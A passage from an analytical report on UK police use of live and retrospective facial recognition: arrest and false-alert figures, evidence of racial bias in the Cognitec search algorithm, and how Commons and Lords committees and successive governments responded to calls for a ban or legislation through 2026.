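The newest annual figures, from South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, are 1,010 arrests and more than 3.5 million faces scanned in London in 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reported 12 false alerts for the year. SC Media reported 173 arrests from a six-month pilot in Croydon with cameras fixed to street furniture. By contrast, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a trial and made no arrests directly from the technology.

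| Deployments | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Faces scanned per arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metropolitan Police, to February 2020 | 150,000 to 500,000 | About 146 | 9 or 10 | 15,000 to 56,000 |
| Metropolitan Police, 2022 | 144,000 | Not given | 8 | 18,000 |
| South Wales Police, 2023 | 819,943 | 0 | 5 | 164,000 |
| Metropolitan Police, 2025 | 3.5 million | 12 | 1,010 | 3,500 |
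| Croydon pilot | 470,000 | Not given | 173 | 2,700 |
| British Transport Police trial | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 | No arrests |

The Croydon and railway cameras scanned similar numbers of people but produced very different results. The location and the watchlist probably explain more of the difference than the software does.

In 2025, 0.56% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were false, according to South East Londoner, down from 87.5% in 2020. There were twelve false alerts, which implies about 2,100 alerts in total. Roughly half therefore led to an arrest, and nearly all the rest correctly identified someone police did not arrest. Some of these people were under court conditions that officers wanted to check. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, for example, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions.

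Carlo was right to concede in 2025 that the algorithm had improved. The force now makes about a hundred times as many arrests in one year as in the whole period she described in 2021, so her argument from poor results no longer holds. The force also scans far more people, so her objection to the scale of the scanning still applies.

It is still unclear whether the system is racially biased. Eight of the ten people it wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the others for less than five minutes each.

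That reassurance depends on how many of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more black people out of ten about once in 18 times. If 40% were, it would do so only about once in 80 times, which statisticians would normally call significant. Even then, the cause might be the watchlist rather than the software, because a watchlist with many black people on it gives the system more opportunities to confuse a black passer-by with someone on the list. Chiswick told MPs in 2023 that the force did not analyse its watchlists by ethnicity and deleted them after each deployment, which makes it hard to tell which was responsible.

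### Bias in retrospective searches

Five weeks after Carlo played down accuracy, the government published evidence of serious bias in a different system. Police use it to run about 25,000 retrospective searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on its Cognitec software says that a search finds the right person more than 99% of the time if that person's photograph is in the database. It also says that, in limited circumstances, the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results.

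The full report by the National Physical Laboratory (2025) used the dataset from the Metropolitan Police's equitability study. The false positive rate is the proportion of searches that return a match for someone who is not in the database. According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, this rate at a lower threshold was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. It was 0.4% for black men and 9.9% for black women. These are not rates of wrongful arrest, because a trained operator and an investigating officer must each check the suggested matches.

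Mansfield gave MPs much more reassuring evidence in 2023, when he told them that retrospective searches had been completely accurate for every demographic group. But he had tested NEC's software, and Chiswick said at the same hearing that the Metropolitan Police ran its retrospective searches through the national database, which used Cognitec's. Mansfield's result therefore did not apply to the searches the force was making at the time.

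The bias affected the use of facial recognition that Carlo had found easiest to accept, and the police response to it supports her request for legislation on that use. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police had known of the bias for more than a year. According to Briefly's summary of the investigation, which has the same title, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

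The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only shortly before the public did. In the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter and bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the new algorithm says it can search accurately at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups. The *Summary* also says any later change to those settings is an operational policy decision for the police.

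## What did the committees recommend, and what did governments do?

No committee that heard from Carlo or Big Brother Watch is known to have recommended a permanent ban on live facial recognition. The Commons Science and Technology Committee came closest in 2019, when it asked the government to suspend use of the technology until there was a law governing it. The Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee wanted a law but no immediate pause. Conservative ministers rejected both proposals. The present Labour government has promised legislation but is expanding police use of the cameras in the meantime.

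### The Commons reports of 2018 and 2019

The UK Parliament's Science and Technology Committee said in *Biometrics strategy and forensic services* (May 2018) that police should not use facial recognition beyond the pilots already under way until the government had fully resolved concerns about effectiveness and bias. It wanted ministers and Parliament to decide on any wider use, and asked the government to promise MPs a debate and a vote. The Home Office minister, Baroness Williams, had told the committee that deployment was an operational decision for the police.

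Some of the committee's doubts came from Big Brother Watch's research. The committee cited the Metropolitan Police figures in the group's *Face Off* report and correctly presented them as the accuracy of the system's matches. It took the figures from the published report, not from evidence to the inquiry, and did not name Carlo when discussing them.

Carlo complained that police had adopted the technology without a vote in Parliament. The committee let the trials continue, and its conditions concerned the software rather than a vote. Police could have met them with a system that worked well and treated ethnic groups equally, even if it still scanned everyone.

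Ministers did not promise a vote in the government's reply, which Parliament published that October. They said the trials were helping to show how useful the technology was and that a person always intervened before any significant decision. A new oversight board, which had first met in July, would advise on whether the law needed to change.

The Home Affairs Committee's "Policing for the future" report, published the same month, is not known to contain any recommendation on facial recognition.

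The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee returned to the subject in 2019 and found that little had improved. On 18 July it called for a moratorium on the current use of live facial recognition, this time including trials. It said no trials should take place until the government had introduced a legislative framework, issued guidance on how to run trials, and set up a system to oversee and evaluate them.

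The committee based its call for a moratorium on what it called growing evidence from "respected, independent bodies". The Home Office's ethics advisers had found a lack of independent oversight, and the Information Commissioner had opened an investigation. The Biometrics Commissioner, who oversaw police use of DNA and fingerprints, said most of the police service would like a proper legal framework, because without one each new technology would face a challenge in court. The committee cited Big Brother Watch's submission as a source on the group's legal action against the Metropolitan Police and for figures on custody photographs, but not as grounds for the moratorium.

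This recommendation is the closest any committee has come to what Carlo wanted. It would have stopped live facial recognition at once, but only until Parliament legislated. Carlo went further two years later, telling the Lords that she could not envisage any lawful form of overt live use.

Big Brother Watch's evidence had a clearer role in the committee's work on custody photographs. The High Court ruled in 2012 that police could not lawfully keep photographs of unconvicted people indefinitely, but forces continued to do so. People could apply for deletion, but by October 2017 only 67 had done so at the 37 forces that supplied figures. The committee quoted the group's evidence that the Police National Database held 23 million custody images, 10 million of them searchable by face. The 10 million figure is doubtful, since the committee had reported 16.6 million searchable images a year earlier.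 The committee told forces to give manual deletion a higher priority, and according to the BBC's *MPs call for halt to police's use of live facial recognition*, it also wanted the government to invest in software that would delete the images automatically. The Biometrics Commissioner and the Information Commissioner's Office had raised the same problem, so the recommendation did not depend on Big Brother Watch alone.

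The government took 20 months to reply, and its answer was published on 19 March 2021 as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator* (2021). The Court of Appeal had by then ruled against South Wales Police in *Bridges*, but ministers still rejected the moratorium. According to Biometric Update's *UK government rejects live CCTV face biometrics moratorium*, they said the legal framework was strong and the ruling largely confirmed this.

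They also said that South Wales Police was making about 100 identifications a month with facial recognition. A Home Office minister later gave the same figure for retrospective searches. If both were describing the same work, the figure was irrelevant to the committee's call to suspend live scanning.

### The Lords report "Technology rules?"

The Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee published "Technology rules?" on 30 March 2022, five months after Carlo gave evidence. The committee covered facial recognition and every other advanced tool used to apply the law, including software that predicts crime, and concluded that the police were working in "a new Wild West".

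The Justice and Home Affairs Committee's main proposal was an Act of Parliament to set general principles, with detailed regulations to set minimum standards. According to Computer Weekly, the committee thought this would keep the tools safe and ethical without an over-prescriptive law that stifled innovation. SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022) lists the other recommendations. An independent national body would test each tool against scientific standards, and no force could use a tool until the body had certified it. After a transition period, the same rule would apply to tools already in use. Public bodies would have to register their algorithms or face penalties, and to publish an assessment of the risks, including bias, each time they used a tool in a new setting.

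The committee did not recommend a ban or a moratorium on live facial recognition. It asked the government to set out when it would be willing to use moratoriums in future, and said the national body should be able to refuse to certify a new tool in those circumstances. Its general approach helps explain why it recommended neither. Baroness Sanderson, a Conservative member, later said the committee had begun from the view that AI was a fact of modern life and could make the police more efficient. The chair, Baroness Hamwee, wanted to welcome innovation and regulate it. These are general reasons for preferring regulation, and they do not directly answer Carlo's argument that no form of overt live scanning could be proportionate.

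Certification could still have forced the police to stop using live facial recognition if it had failed the national body's tests after the transition period. But Hamwee explained that police would themselves decide whether each deployment was necessary and proportionate. Accurate software could therefore have passed, and officers would have kept much of the discretion that Carlo objected to.

The table compares Carlo and Big Brother Watch's 2021 requests with the committee's recommendations and the government's position the following year.

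| Request in 2021 | Committee's recommendation | Government's position in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban overt live facial recognition in public | No ban | Bans suit technologies that could injure or kill |
| Suspend newer retrospective tools | No immediate pause; ministers to say when they would use moratoriums | No new powers to stop a tool |
| Legislate for matching against custody photographs | An Act of general principles covering all advanced tools | Existing law is adequate |
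| Create a public register | A compulsory register with penalties | Transparency should stay voluntary in form |
| Require bias testing | Published impact assessments and certification before use | Certification is costly and can create false confidence |
| Tighten procurement | Better guidance, and a choice of certified products | Forces are responsible for what they buy |

Big Brother Watch and the committee were closest on the register and on testing. Both also worried about officials who simply accept a computer's recommendations. To address this, Big Brother Watch wanted to change the legal definition of an automated decision, while the committee preferred compulsory training and tools that explain their results.

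This overlap does not show that Carlo persuaded the committee, because many others gave evidence and SCL's summary does not attribute any recommendation to a particular witness. Carlo and the committee differed most clearly over a ban, the request that mattered most to her.

### The government's reply and the debate

The government rejected the national body, the certification system and the proposed Act in its June 2022 *Government Response to the Report "Technology rules?"*. Computing's *Government rejects Lords proposals on police facial recognition* reports that ministers acknowledged the issues but urged "a long-term perspective". They also opposed a legal duty of transparency, because they thought police might then publish only what the law required. Hamwee wrote to the Home Secretary that the committee was "disheartened".

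Peers debated the report on 28 November 2022 (Hansard, *Technology Rules*, 2022), and members of all the main parties criticised the government's reply. Sanderson said the committee had not expected ministers to dismiss the report so roundly. The government had cited a national database of child abuse images as an example of good technology, but the Home Office had helped to develop that database and all forces used it. Sanderson said it was misleading to treat this as normal when 43 forces could each buy whatever they liked.

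Baroness Chakrabarti compared the proposed law to the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which set rules for police powers a few years after the Brixton riots. She said Parliament should act before a scandal this time. The comparison supports legislation but not a ban, since the 1984 Act regulates arrests and searches without banning them.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had not sat on the committee, noted that it had "stopped short" of a moratorium, which he called a vital first step. He also named Big Brother Watch as one of many organisations that thought police guidance was no substitute for legislation. That year the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had called for a moratorium until Parliament passed a comprehensive law.

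The retired judge Lord Hope described a case from his time in the criminal appeal court. A man convicted on evidence from an early facial recognition system had been unable to get an expert to challenge it because of problems with legal aid. The judges set the conviction aside. At the retrial he had an expert, and the jury convicted him again. Hope argued that a trial is unfair if the defendant cannot test such evidence, even when the evidence turns out to be sound.

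Lord Sharpe, the Home Office minister, said he was "not presently persuaded" by the committee's overall recommendations. He argued that a statutory ethics panel might override locally elected officials, and that bad actors might learn to game certification. He did not fully answer the committee's question about moratoriums, but said the law already banned some technologies that could cause death or injury, and that the tools in the report did not carry that level of risk.

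Sharpe described *Bridges* as a "compliance failure" by South Wales Police. He said the court had confirmed that the common law gave police a legal basis, and that new guidance from the College of Policing now covered whom forces could look for and where. He was right that the court did not require an Act of Parliament. But the phrase suggests that officers had broken adequate rules, whereas the court had found that the force's policies left them too much discretion.

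### The Lords letter of 2024, and shops

The Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee held one more hearing on live facial recognition, in December 2023. It heard from two police witnesses, an NEC executive and Karen Yeung, but not from Carlo.

The following month Hamwee wrote to the Home Secretary, James Cleverly, that the committee was "deeply concerned". According to Computer Weekly's *Lords question legality of police facial recognition* (2024), the committee thought live facial recognition lacked a clear legal basis and that no rigorous standards or regulatory system controlled its use. Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition law and regulatory framework needed* adds that peers wanted Parliament to examine the lack of regulation and wanted the public to know that police might one day scan large populations over wide areas.

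Although three of the four witnesses came from the police or their supplier, the committee reached a conclusion in its letter close to Carlo's on the state of the law. It did not adopt her remedy. Edgar reports in *Facial Recognition Regulation Needed, House of Lords Says* that the committee wanted legislation quickly partly because the technology might be valuable to the police.

Later in 2024 the committee examined shoplifting, and Big Brother Watch sent it the submission on shops. According to Computer Weekly, the government's position was that facial recognition helped the police identify offenders and that ministers kept its use under constant review. No law specific to shops is known to have followed.

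### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

Carlo gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025. On 18 December its chair, Lord Alton, wrote to the Home Secretary with concerns about the use of facial recognition on children and about racial and gender bias. The letter does not appear to have resulted from Carlo's evidence. Alton later explained that reporting by Liberty's investigative journalists had prompted the committee to write about children, and the concern about race drew on test results that the Home Office had published in December.

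The policing minister, Sarah Jones, replied in February 2026. She said that forces would pilot the Home Office's new algorithm for retrospective searches.

Alton was not satisfied and wrote a second letter, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), dated 19 March. He asked whether police outside the pilot were still using the old, biased algorithm, and whether the rules limited police to the settings at which the new one showed no significant bias. He also asked how many people police had arrested after a false identification. Newspapers had recently reported the arrest of an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away.

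Alton also pointed out that the government planned to put 40 more live facial recognition vans in town centres even though Jones had called the existing legal framework "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand". Alton asked whether wider use should wait for the new law.

This comes close to proposing a moratorium on expansion, though the committee phrased it as a question and acknowledged that the technology could help victims of crime. The letter does not mention Carlo or Big Brother Watch. Alton asked for a reply by 13 April, but no reply is known. The committee's wider inquiry on AI regulation is not known to have produced a report, so the letters are the best evidence of its view.

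### The law in December 2026

The government accepted the case for new legislation in its consultation on police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. The consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026, according to the data protection regulator's page *Home Office consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (ICO, 2026).

The Home Office's consultation covered several of Carlo's complaints. techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* reports that the Home Office asked how serious a crime should be before police may use the technology, and whether some uses should need approval from a senior officer or an independent body. It also asked when police should be able to search passport and immigration records, which Carlo had warned MPs and peers about that autumn. The Home Office proposed a single regulator that could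 set standards, investigate misuse and enforce the rules. Ministers had rejected a similar national body in 2022, though the Lords committee had wanted that body to approve tools before police used them.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supported the plan but wanted a regulator with real authority. His *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026) called this a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to get the law right. The previous government had planned to abolish the surveillance camera part of his post.

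Ministers have never conceded that police are acting without legal authority. Westminster Brief's *Facial Recognition Technology* reports that a minister told Parliament there was "an established legal basis" but that a new framework would provide clearer and more specific rules. A member asked the government to stop using the biased search algorithm until it could be improved. The minister replied that the police inspectorate would report on it urgently and that facial recognition was useful in the meantime.

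The government's position is consistent, because a law can survive a court challenge and still be confusing. The High Court's ruling on the Metropolitan Police's policy supports the government's view for that force. A national expansion is harder to defend under rules that the policing minister herself calls difficult to understand, because human rights law requires that people be able to find out and foresee how the state may interfere with their private lives.

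In May 2026 the government included its plans for facial recognition in the King's Speech, the list of intended laws that opens a session of Parliament. In July the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, appeared before the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee. Its new chair, Lord Foster of Bath, asked why ministers still could not say what the law would contain, five months after the consultation had closed, and why they had let police move from vans to fixed cameras before there was a proper law.

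*UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports Mahmood's view that a legal basis already existed, but that only about 18 of the 43 forces used live facial recognition and a wider rollout needed consistent rules. The planned police reform bill would provide clearer rules and independent oversight by a single expert body. She wanted the rules to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology, and said the details were still being worked out. When a peer pressed her about shops, she replied that this was "not an unregulated space" because data protection law applied.

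A flexible law would carry a risk for campaigners, because if ministers could change the limits by regulation, they could also relax them without another Act. Big Brother Watch wants the permitted offences written into the law itself for a similar reason. The bill would also give police express permission for live scanning, which is the opposite of the ban Carlo asked for in 2021.

Mahmood told the committee to expect more later in the year. The government is not known to have published detailed provisions on facial recognition or a response to the consultation since then. Police therefore still rely on the same general law as when Carlo addressed the committee in 2021.
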